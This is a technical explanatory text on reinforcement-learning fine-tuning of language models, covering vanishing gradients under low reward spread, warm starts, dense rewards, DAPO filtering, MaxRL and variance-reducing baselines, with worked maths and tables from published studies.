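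BLEU and ROUGE are computed only on finished texts. A single score for a twenty-token text doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it, so each estimate of the gradient is noisy, but scoring only at the end does not make the exact gradient small. The exact gradient averages over all possible outputs, weighting each token by the mean final score of the texts that continue from it. With enough samples, it therefore becomes clear which tokens lead to higher scores.

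The exact gradient shrinks when the reward hardly varies across outputs. If every output has a reward of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 whatever the model does, so its gradient is zero. More samples would only bring the estimate closer to zero. Real rewards are seldom constant, so it matters how quickly the gradient shrinks as the rewards get closer together.

### A model with two outputs

Suppose an input has only two possible outputs, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The model has a single adjustable number $z$, the raw score of the correct output, while the raw score of the wrong one stays at zero. Softmax, the function that language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities, gives the correct output the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is then simply $p$, and the two gradients are

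$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\log p}{dz}=1-p$$

The RL gradient is $p$ times the maximum likelihood gradient, so at $p=0.001$ it is a thousandth as large. The maximum likelihood gradient is largest where the model is most wrong, while the RL gradient is largest at $p=0.5$ and almost vanishes near $p=0$ and $p=1$. A tiny gradient does no harm near $p=1$, where the model has little left to learn, but it slows learning near $p=0$, where the model still has much left to learn.

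Gradient flow, the limit of very many very small training steps, shows what this costs in time. Let $z$ change at a rate equal to its gradient, starting from $z_0=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$. The time until the correct output reaches a probability of 0.5 is

$$t_{\text{RL}}=e^{-z_0}-e^{z_0}-2z_0,\qquad t_{\text{MLE}}=1-z_0-e^{z_0}$$

| Starting probability | RL gradient | Maximum likelihood gradient | RL time | Maximum likelihood time |
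|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability makes RL take about ten times as long, while maximum likelihood needs only 2 or 3 more units of time. Both columns use exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the difference. In practice, sampling makes the problem worse, because at $p=0.001$ a group of 64 outputs contains no correct one 94% of the time.

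Raising the learning rate a thousandfold would compensate for the small gradient only if the model trained on this input alone, because the same rate applies to every input. An input at $p=0.5$ has an RL gradient of 0.25, which is 250 times the gradient at $p=0.001$, so a rate high enough for the hard input would ruin what the model learns from the easy one. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same drawback.

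### A bound for real language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the effect holds for any language model that produces its token probabilities with softmax. Their measure is the reward standard deviation $\sigma$: how much the score varies among the outputs the model would sample for one input. In the example with two outputs, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the RL gradient is exactly $\sigma^2$. For rewards between −1 and 1 and outputs of $L$ tokens, their Theorem 1 states that

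$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can move the model's raw token scores. The expected reward does not appear in the bound. An input whose outputs all score 0.2 gets as little gradient as one whose outputs all score 0.9, although the first has far more room to improve.

The proof splits the outputs into those whose reward lies within some distance $c$ of the average and those whose reward is farther away. The contributions of the first group almost cancel and total at most $2L\gamma c$. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the second group to $\sigma^2/c^2$, so that group contributes at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$. Setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ gives the theorem. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound by subtracting the average reward as a baseline, which leaves the gradient unchanged.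 For any output, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ has length at most $2L\gamma$, and the average distance of the reward from its mean is at most $\sigma$, so the gradient's length is at most $2L\gamma\sigma$.

PPO maximises a slightly different objective, but it doesn't escape the bound. Razin and colleagues showed that its gradient differs from the expected-reward gradient by at most

$$\frac{12L\gamma}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\theta,p_{\text{old}})$$

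Here $\delta$ sets the width of PPO's clipping band (0.2 for a band from 0.8 to 1.2). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the current model and the model that generated the batch assign to any set of outputs. The two models are identical at the first update on each batch, so the extra term starts at zero and stays small as long as the updates are small. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not help much either, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, and an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing to that.

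These bounds are only ceilings. Because $L$ and $\gamma$ can be large, they don't reveal how small $\sigma$ must be before training stalls in a real model. Razin and colleagues therefore also worked out the training time in a simple case: a linear classifier whose training inputs are all at right angles to one another, so that learning one doesn't affect the others. For an input that the classifier gets wrong, with equal probability on every wrong label, the time until it gets the input right is

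$$t_{\text{RL}}=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad t_{\text{MLE}}=\mathcal O\!\left(\ln\frac1\sigma\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of" and $\mathcal O$ "at most on the order of". At $p=0.001$ in the earlier example, $1/\sigma^2$ is about 1,001, close to the 1,013 units that RL needed.

Real networks share parameters between inputs, so progress on easy inputs could help with hard ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to language models in general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of the average reward variance to the power −1/3, a weaker dependence than in the linear case. When the variance is small, the gradient also changes slowly, so it cannot recover quickly during training. This result assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

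The 2025 paper also showed that a model can learn slowly from a reward that ranks all outputs perfectly, if the reward gives good and bad outputs nearly the same score. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward whose scores varied more sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward. That might be why training on METEOR raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did in Dognin and colleagues' runs with T5-large, though this is only a guess.

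### Reward spread in GRUE

Razin and colleagues then repeated the GRUE experiments with the same models, GPT-2 and T5-base, but made the comparison fairer. They used the same film reviews to train models with both methods, and for questions about stories (NarrativeQA), they left out the extra question-answering data used for maximum likelihood in the original experiments. To estimate the reward spread, they sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per task.

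NarrativeQA and the table-description task ToTTo had many inputs whose rewards had almost no spread and a low average, and CommonGen had a noticeable number of them. Ramamurthy and colleagues had listed the same three tasks as needing a warm start. The table gives average rewards on the training inputs, which are the most direct measure of whether the optimiser worked. The last two columns give the correlation, across inputs, between the initial reward spread and the size of the change in average reward.

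| Task (reward) | No training | RL alone | Maximum likelihood | Correlation, RL | Correlation, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo (BLEU) | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen (METEOR) | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| News summaries (METEOR) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
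| Everyday dialogue (METEOR) | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Film reviews (sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

RL made almost no progress on NarrativeQA. Under RL, rewards changed less for inputs whose outputs initially had little spread in reward, while under maximum likelihood the spread made almost no difference. Razin and colleagues looked at individual outputs and found that the starting model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. If none of its likely outputs is an answer, they all earn similarly low rewards, so the spread is small. Across the seven tasks, RL fell further behind maximum likelihood when more inputs had little spread.

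The evidence is weaker for CommonGen, where a correlation of 0.18 leaves most of the differences between inputs unexplained. In translation, RL reached a higher training reward than maximum likelihood, but it scored 0.299 on the test set, compared with 0.337 for maximum likelihood and 0.307 for the model before any training. A vanishing gradient cannot explain this result. The gain in training reward did not carry over to new inputs, or to the decoding method used for testing, which Ramamurthy and colleagues had already found to cause problems in translation.

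Seven tasks are also too few to establish a cause. If a model's outputs on a task all score alike, it probably also rarely produces a good one, so poor exploration could explain the results just as well.

### Tests with exact gradients

To rule out exploration as the cause, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every possible answer. They trained a different type of network on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and pairs of sentences rated for similarity (STS-B).

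They first trained each network to spread its probability evenly over several arbitrary labels per example (five for the images and three for the sentence pairs). They then gave every example one correct label, with a reward of 1 for that label and −1 for all others. For 90% of the examples, the correct label was one the network had already learned for that example, so the rewards of its likely answers varied. For the other 10%, the correct label was a different one, so nearly all the probability was on answers with a reward of −1.

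RL quickly learned the 90% group but failed to reach a high reward on the other group, even after 5,000 passes through the data. Maximum likelihood reached the maximum reward on both. The outcome was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser made the problem worse.

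These tests show that RL still does poorly with exact gradients when the rewards have almost no spread, but not how often language models are in that state. The first phase of training was designed to push the correct label's probability close to zero, and a general model may rarely be so wrong about a translation.

### Why a short warm start helps

On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues also tried three standard ways to help RL make progress: raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature (which flattens the model's probabilities), and adding an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out). The table shows the best of three settings for each.

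| Training on NarrativeQA | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| RL alone, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher temperature | 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.080 |
| Maximum likelihood, then RL | 0.537 |

All three methods made things worse, and the same happened on ToTTo and CommonGen. A higher learning rate does not change the balance between inputs. The other two methods flatten the probabilities, which can make the gradient larger, but with so many possible texts, this mostly leads to different bad outputs.

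Maximum likelihood alone reached 0.493, so RL accounts for only part of the rise from 0.101 to 0.537. A much shorter warm start shows RL's contribution more clearly. With 40% of the usual training steps on only 1% of the inputs, followed by RL, the model reached about 0.52. That is 96% of the reward it got from the full warm start and RL, and slightly more than full maximum likelihood training achieved alone. Before RL, the briefly trained model was well behind the fully trained one, and RL then closed almost the entire gap. The short warm start also greatly reduced the number of inputs with little reward spread, as the theory predicts.

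Razin and colleagues conclude that the first phase need not require much computation or human labelling. But ROUGE needs a reference for every input that RL trains on, so only a reward that works without references would avoid the need for the other 99% of the labels. The result also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a warm start both increases the spread of rewards and makes good outputs easier to find.

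Some current warm starts don't need human references. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to solve about 7,000 school mathematics problems in many different ways. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions and then applied GRPO. Their results suggest that a warm start can prepare a model for RL without improving its accuracy much beforehand. Fine-tuning on up to 64 solutions per problem raised the average accuracy of a single attempt on six benchmarks only from 11.1% to 11.5%. But after RL, the fine-tuned model's chance of getting at least one of 64 attempts right was 2 to 7 percentage points higher on each benchmark than that of a model trained with RL alone.

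RRV and colleagues describe a different way for the gradient to vanish. If the model gives one token a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, a policy gradient step after sampling it changes that probability by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. This factor is 0.0001 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, compared with 0.25 when two tokens share the probability equally. Learning several solutions per problem should spread the model's probability over more tokens. Razin and colleagues considered this problem and thought it unlikely to matter, because language models rarely give almost all their probability to one output. Both can be right, because a model can be nearly certain of most individual tokens and still have many possible outputs if a few tokens remain uncertain.

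### Does partial credit solve the problem?

BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit, but partial credit is no use to RL if all the outputs get the same amount. Razin and colleagues describe the rewards in this setting as not sparse. On NarrativeQA the reward was ROUGE-L, which gives credit for words that the output and the reference share in the same order, and the starting model averaged 0.110. A model that continues the story instead of answering will get credit for a few common words such as "the" in every sample, so its samples may all score about the same.

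Partial credit helps only when it distinguishes between outputs that the model actually writes, as the sentence about the committee's budget also illustrates. When the reference word "approved" had a probability of 0.5, the average RL step was a fifth of the size of the maximum likelihood step. At a probability of 0.001, it would be 1/2,500 of the size, even though outputs with "passed" or "rejected" would still get a BLEU of about 0.6.

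*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested whether a more finely graded reward can compensate for a poor starting model. In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation. The sparse reward gave credit only for the full quotation, while the dense reward also gave credit for similar text, based on how many single-character edits would turn it into the target. In the other task, the model had to solve one problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The sparse reward gave credit only for the right answer. For the dense reward, a second language model looked for five steps of the known solution and gave more credit for the later ones, to discourage stopping early.

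| Starting model, unmodified | Task | Success before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues also changed the starting models before RL. Fine-tuning the four quotation models on the quotation raised their initial success rates to between 8% and 43%, and sparse RL then raised all four above 92%. Training them to avoid the quotation lowered the rate to zero, and RL with either reward failed to raise it again.

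The dense reward made a large difference for two of the unmodified models, most of all on the mathematics problem. There is no single starting probability above which the sparse reward works, since it was enough at 3.5% on the quotation but not at 3.9% on the mathematics problem.

Clay and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows. In the two cases where the dense reward clearly rescued training, the starting model already succeeded 0.48% and 3.92% of the time. When the target quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples, which puts its probability below roughly 0.03%, the dense reward failed too. It may have failed because all of that model's outputs were about equally far from the quotation, or because the KL penalty discourages outputs that the starting model almost never writes.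 The mathematics reward was also built around the known solution to a single problem, which was used for both training and testing. BLEU and ROUGE are more like the edit-distance reward, which helped less.

Partial credit can also train the model towards the wrong output. A model that had already learned the quotation produced fewer exact matches with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because close approximations already received most of the credit. On the mathematics problem, the model trained to avoid the answer reached an average dense reward of about 0.6 without ever giving the right answer. The dense reward was exactly 0.6 for a known near miss, 118 instead of 117, and also for completing all five steps without the answer.

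### Discarding prompts without spread

With binary rewards, all the samples in a group often receive the same score. GRPO then gives every output a weight of zero, because each score equals the group's mean. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, handles this with a filter called dynamic sampling. It draws 16 answers per prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, adding this filter last, after several other additions to GRPO, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

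The filter prevents uninformative prompts from diluting the batch, but it doesn't create a gradient for hard ones. At a success probability of 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, so the filter discards such a prompt almost every time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection and instead draws more samples for hard prompts, to raise the chance that at least one is correct.

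Filtering also takes extra computation. Training *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a mathematics model for Chinese schools, required generating 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) measured over 25% more time per training step, with no guaranteed improvement on the task. *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance sooner with filtering despite the extra samples, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway.

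*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that, on hard prompts, the filter amplifies the average weight of wrong answers much more than that of right ones. With 16 samples and a success probability of 0.001, the average weight of a wrong answer grows about 67-fold, while that of a right answer hardly changes. This is less serious than it sounds, because the average grows when the filter removes wrong answers whose weight was zero, and the positive and negative weights still cancel within each remaining group.

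### Giving rare successes more weight

In the example with two outputs, the RL gradient was $p$ times the maximum likelihood gradient, so dividing it by $p$ would remove the difference. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for rewards of 0 or 1 with a method called MaxRL. If $p$ is now the model's total probability of producing any correct output, ordinary RL maximises $p$, while MaxRL aims to maximise $\log p$, whose gradient is $\frac1p\nabla_\theta p$. Unlike maximum likelihood on references, this objective doesn't favour one correct text over another.

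The change to the algorithm is small. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct samples and divides by the number of all samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct samples, $K$, and skips the input if there are none. With the group's mean score as a baseline, the weights in a group of 16 with a single correct answer would be:

| Method | Weight of the correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
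|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| GRPO | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| MaxRL | 15 | −1 |

GRPO partly corrects for the small gradient by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With very large groups, this multiplies the RL gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 32 at $p=0.001$. A full correction would multiply it by 1,000.

MaxRL cannot deliver the full correction either when the number of samples is limited. The logarithm has the expansion

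$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Dividing by the number of correct samples gives, on average, the gradient of the first $N$ terms, which multiplies the RL gradient by $\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$. At $p=0.001$, this factor is about 16 with 16 samples and 120 with 128 samples. With REINFORCE, more samples only reduce the noise, but with MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to $\log p$.

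*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes training an image classifier on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right category, a setting where exact maximum likelihood is also possible. A classifier that guesses evenly among the 1,000 categories starts at $p=0.001$. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while maximum likelihood improved steadily and MaxRL came close to it when given enough samples. On mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. The paper concludes that some of the limitations people attribute to RL come from the choice of objective, not from optimisation or sampling. The ImageNet result supports this well, because MaxRL and REINFORCE both learned from the model's own samples and differed only in how they weighted them.

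The correction helps less with BLEU and ROUGE. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* covers only rewards of 0 or 1 and notes that the method does not extend directly to graded scores. The most obvious extension maximises the logarithm of the expected reward, which divides the RL gradient by the average score. On NarrativeQA, where the average is 0.11, this would make the gradient about nine times larger. In the budget example, where "approved" has a probability of 0.001 and the average score is 0.6, the step would grow from 1/2,500 of the maximum likelihood step to about 1/1,500.

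## Gradient variance and credit assignment across tokens

A vanishing gradient would hinder RL even if the training program could compute the gradient exactly. In practice, the program estimates it from a few sampled outputs, which adds noise. Much of that noise comes from multiplying the log-probability gradient of every token in an output by the same score.

### One score for every token

Write $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$ for the contribution of token $t$. One sampled output then gives the gradient estimate $r(x,y)\sum_t s_t$. Suppose every possible output has the same score $c$. There is nothing to learn, and the estimate is zero on average, because each $s_t$ averages to zero over the tokens the model might pick. Individual estimates are not zero, however. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

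$$\mathbb E\Big\|c\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2=c^2\sum_t\mathbb E\|s_t\|^2$$

The products of different tokens' terms average to zero because the later $s_t$ has mean zero given any preceding tokens. The variance is therefore a sum of contributions from each token, so it tends to grow with length.

When scores differ between outputs, the products no longer drop out of the variance. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact variance as the sum of the tokens' variances plus twice the covariances between them. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ignores the covariances and predicts that variance is proportional to length. To test this on Qwen2.5-7B, He, Luo and colleagues sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and measured the squared distance between each answer's gradient in part of the last layer and the average of all 128. The distance rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

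The maximum likelihood gradient is noisy too, because it depends on which references are in each small batch. If the model matched the distribution of references exactly, a reference would be statistically the same as a sample from the model, and the maximum likelihood gradient would be as noisy as REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1. According to an undated essay, *bits per sample*, RL is noisiest early in training, when successes are rare, while next-token prediction is noisiest late, when most of the remaining error concerns things nobody could predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour.

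Maximum likelihood gives the model a separate target at every position. If the model would have gone wrong at three places in a reference, the loss corrects it at those three places. RL on a sequence-level metric provides only one number for the whole output, with no target for each position.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens were responsible for the score. In a simple example, a model generates twenty tokens, choosing between two equally likely tokens at each position, with separate parameters for each position. Only the tenth choice affects the reward, which is 1 or 0, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.5. In every sample, the tenth position gets a push of 0.25 in the right direction, and each of the other nineteen gets a push of 0.25 in a random direction. The noise (the standard deviation of the estimate) is therefore $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$ times the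 signal (its mean), and averaging 19 samples makes them equal. With 1,000 tokens, it would take 999 samples.

### Rare successes

Noise can also swamp the signal when there is only one choice to make. In the earlier example with two outputs, the correct one had probability $p$ and reward 1, and the wrong one had reward 0. A single sample gives a gradient estimate of $1-p$ if it is correct and zero otherwise. The mean is $p(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)^3}$, so

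$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

At $p=0.001$ this ratio is 31.6. Averaging $N$ samples divides it by $\sqrt N$, so it takes 999 samples to make the noise as small as the signal. Maximum likelihood with the correct output as its reference gives a gradient of 0.999 with no noise.

Subtracting the average reward, $p$, as a baseline changes the standard deviation to $|1-2p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

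| Probability of success | Noise ÷ signal, no baseline | Noise ÷ signal, baseline $p$ | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 64 times as large |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.7 | −21% |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.8 | −2% |
| 0.001 | 31.61 | 31.58 | −0.2% |

When the success probability $p$ is 0.5, success and failure give the same gradient estimate, so the variance is zero. At $p=0.001$, a success gives an estimate of almost 1 and a failure gives one millionth. Nearly all of the expected gradient therefore comes from one sample in a thousand, and no baseline of this kind can compensate for how rare successes are. At $p=0.9$, the baseline increases the variance, because the occasional failure now gives an estimate nine times the average.

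The average reward is evidently not always the best baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, start from a classical formula for the one that minimises variance. With $S=\sum_t s_t$,

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[r\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

The baseline that minimizes variance is an average of the rewards in which outputs with larger gradients count for more. With two outputs, where the correct one has probability $p$ and reward 1 and the other has reward 0, this baseline equals $1-p$. Every sample then gives the same gradient estimate, $p(1-p)$, so the noise is zero at any $p$. This works only because, with two outputs, discouraging the wrong one is the same as encouraging the right one. If there are 1,000 equally likely outputs and one is correct, the baseline equals the average reward, 0.001, and removes only 0.1% of the variance. A language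 model has many possible wrong outputs, so it is much closer to this second case.

### Practical baselines and their costs

The baseline that takes the least compute is a running average of all rewards so far. It needs no extra samples, but it is the same for every input. If outputs for an easy sentence score 0.9 on average and those for a hard one score 0.3, a baseline of 0.6 raises the probability of nearly every sampled output for the easy sentence and lowers it for nearly every sampled output for the hard one. These changes cancel on average, but each adds noise to the gradient estimate.

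*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced self-critical training, the method Dognin and colleagues used for graph-to-text generation. It replaces the running average with the score of the model's own greedy output for the same input. This baseline adjusts for how hard each input is, but it requires generating one more output per input. Rennie and colleagues first trained a captioning network by maximum likelihood and then used CIDEr as the reward. Maximum likelihood scored 90.9 on CIDEr, MIXER 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3, so switching to RL raised the score about ten times as much as improving the baseline did. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) improved on the greedy baseline with a different one that needs no extra computation.

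If the program samples several outputs for each input, they can serve as baselines for one another. The leave-one-out method weights each output by its score minus the average score of the others. For four outputs that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are +0.27, 0, −0.13 and −0.13. Leaving out an output's own score keeps the baseline independent of that output, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. GRPO's group mean includes that score, which only shrinks every weight by the same factor, here to three quarters of its leave-one-out value. Averaging over the group also reduces the noise, but the program must generate and score every additional output.

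*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these choices on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data. The models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion, had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from a neural network trained on human preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the one in the data set.

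| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Leave-one-out, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Learned baseline for each token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The leave-one-out baseline with two samples beat the running-average baseline by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Adding a third and fourth sample improved results in two columns and worsened them in one.

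### Critics and token-level rewards

The methods in the last two rows of the table use a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far. In the twenty-token example, a perfect critic would predict 0.5 until the tenth token and then either 1 or 0. If training weighted each token by the change it caused in the prediction, only the tenth would get weight, which would remove all the noise.

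Real critics make mistakes, which bias the gradient when a method relies on their predictions in this way. PPO therefore has a setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that controls how much it relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$, a token's weight is the change in the critic's prediction. At $\lambda=1$, it is the actual final score minus the prediction made before the token, so the critic is only a baseline, and its mistakes add noise but no bias. With a perfect critic, $\lambda=1$ would give zero weight to the ten tokens after the decisive one, but the weights of the nine before it would still be noisy.

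Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO with Llama on the dialogue data at $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase, so relying on the critic to reduce noise did more harm than good. The critic also adds to memory use, since PPO may need to hold four models: the model being trained, the critic, the reward model and the fixed starting model for the KL penalty. Lambert lists the savings in memory and GPUs as an attraction of simpler methods. The Kempner Institute's *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* describes repeated sampling as a burden too, and proposes estimating the best achievable value offline so that RL needs only one sample per prompt.

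Rennie and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a critic without training one. For each position in a sampled caption, they kept the words before it, let the model complete the caption greedily, and used the score of the completed caption as the baseline for that position. This should assign credit more precisely, but it brought no significant gain, perhaps because captions are short and leave little room for improvement.

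Another approach spreads the reward itself over the tokens. In translation, Wu and colleagues tested a scheme that rewards each token by the change in BLEU when it joins the text so far. Each token's weight is then the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\big[R(y_{\le k})-R(y_{<k})\big]=R(y)-R(y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the BLEU score, and all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the BLEU of the earlier tokens. The scheme is therefore another baseline and can at most reduce the noise. It raised BLEU by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the three translation directions, for example from 24.70 to 24.72. The BLEU of a partial sentence probably does not predict the BLEU of the full sentence well.

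Token-level rewards can do more if they add new information. A process reward gives credit for correct intermediate steps, as Clay and colleagues' five-step reward did on a single competition problem, but someone must know the steps or be able to judge them. Distillation compares each token of the model's own output with a teacher model's probabilities. *SRPO* (2026), which uses the model as its own teacher, reports that distillation takes 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps than RL with a single final reward. But distillation needs a good source of token probabilities, and training the model to match the teacher may not be the best way to raise a particular metric.

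### Does a strong starting model make variance unimportant?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that high variance is not a practical concern in fine-tuning language models. They say the reports of trouble came from networks with random or weak starting points. A pre-trained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which should make destructively large updates unlikely. Their main evidence is the test of $\lambda$ and the strong results of simple REINFORCE. They also found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that removing the clipping did no harm.

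Maximum likelihood training sharply reduces the gradient noise from each token only when it makes the model nearly certain of the next token. For one choice of token, the average squared gradient with respect to the raw scores is $1-\sum_v\pi_v^2$, where $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$. This is 0.9999 for 10,000 equally likely words and 0.98 for 50, so narrowing the choice from 10,000 words to about 50, as maximum likelihood training did for one of the MIXER networks, hardly reduces the noise, though it makes good outputs far more common. If one of two tokens has a probability of 0.99, the value falls to 0.02.

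The test of $\lambda$ also does not show that variance is harmless. It compares a noisy gradient with a less noisy but biased one, and the bias did more harm than the noise. Leave-one-out sampling reduces noise without adding bias, and it improved the win rates. But lower noise may not account for all of that improvement, because drawing four samples per prompt also gives the model four times as many outputs to learn from.

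The outputs in these experiments were also short. On the dialogue task with Llama, the RL-trained models wrote between 17 and 61 tokens on average. Models that reason through mathematics problems write thousands, and the evidence from them suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve problems in up to 8,192 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with the help of Python code. They used 16 samples per problem and trained only on the current model's own outputs. With GRPO and with leave-one-out baselines, training went well for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and the scores collapsed.

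Their remedy gives each token position its own baseline. At position $t$, it is the average score of the group's outputs, weighted by the squared gradients each output has accumulated up to that point. They approximate these squared gradients from the token probabilities, which the program has already computed, so the method costs almost nothing. It prevented the collapse and reached higher peak scores:

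| Baseline | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| GRPO | 25.3 | 18.5 |
| One optimal baseline per output | 30.1 | 21.2 |
| Optimal baseline per token | 30.3 | 28.1 |

With the new baseline, 4 samples per problem did about as well as 32 while generating 66% to 68% fewer tokens. Some collapses have another cause, a mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. Standard corrections for this mismatch helped in the text-only runs but not in those with Python, while the new baseline worked in both. Runs that used the same formula with a cruder, length-based estimate of the squared gradients collapsed early. Both findings make variance a plausible cause of collapse, separate from the mismatch.

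He and colleagues reduce gradient variance by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its length. For example, if variance is proportional to length, weighting a 100-token answer by 0.8 and a 400-token answer by 0.2 gives 36% less variance than weighting them equally. On CountDown, a number puzzle, a model with 3 billion parameters trained with this weighting added to *DAPO*'s method reached in 375 steps the accuracy that *DAPO*'s method alone reached in 1,000. The weighting is unbiased, as He and colleagues claim, only if long and short answers give the same gradient on average, which may not be true when one kind is more often correct.

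Li and colleagues dispute the premise. In their runs, outputs of equal length differed widely in accumulated squared gradient, and within a group the longer outputs tended to have less of it. The two studies measured different things, since He and colleagues computed actual gradients for part of the network and Li and colleagues estimated them from token probabilities. Length probably predicts accumulated squared gradient fairly well for some questions and poorly for others. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), length also affects the size of each update, because longer outputs have more influence on the model when there is a single final reward.

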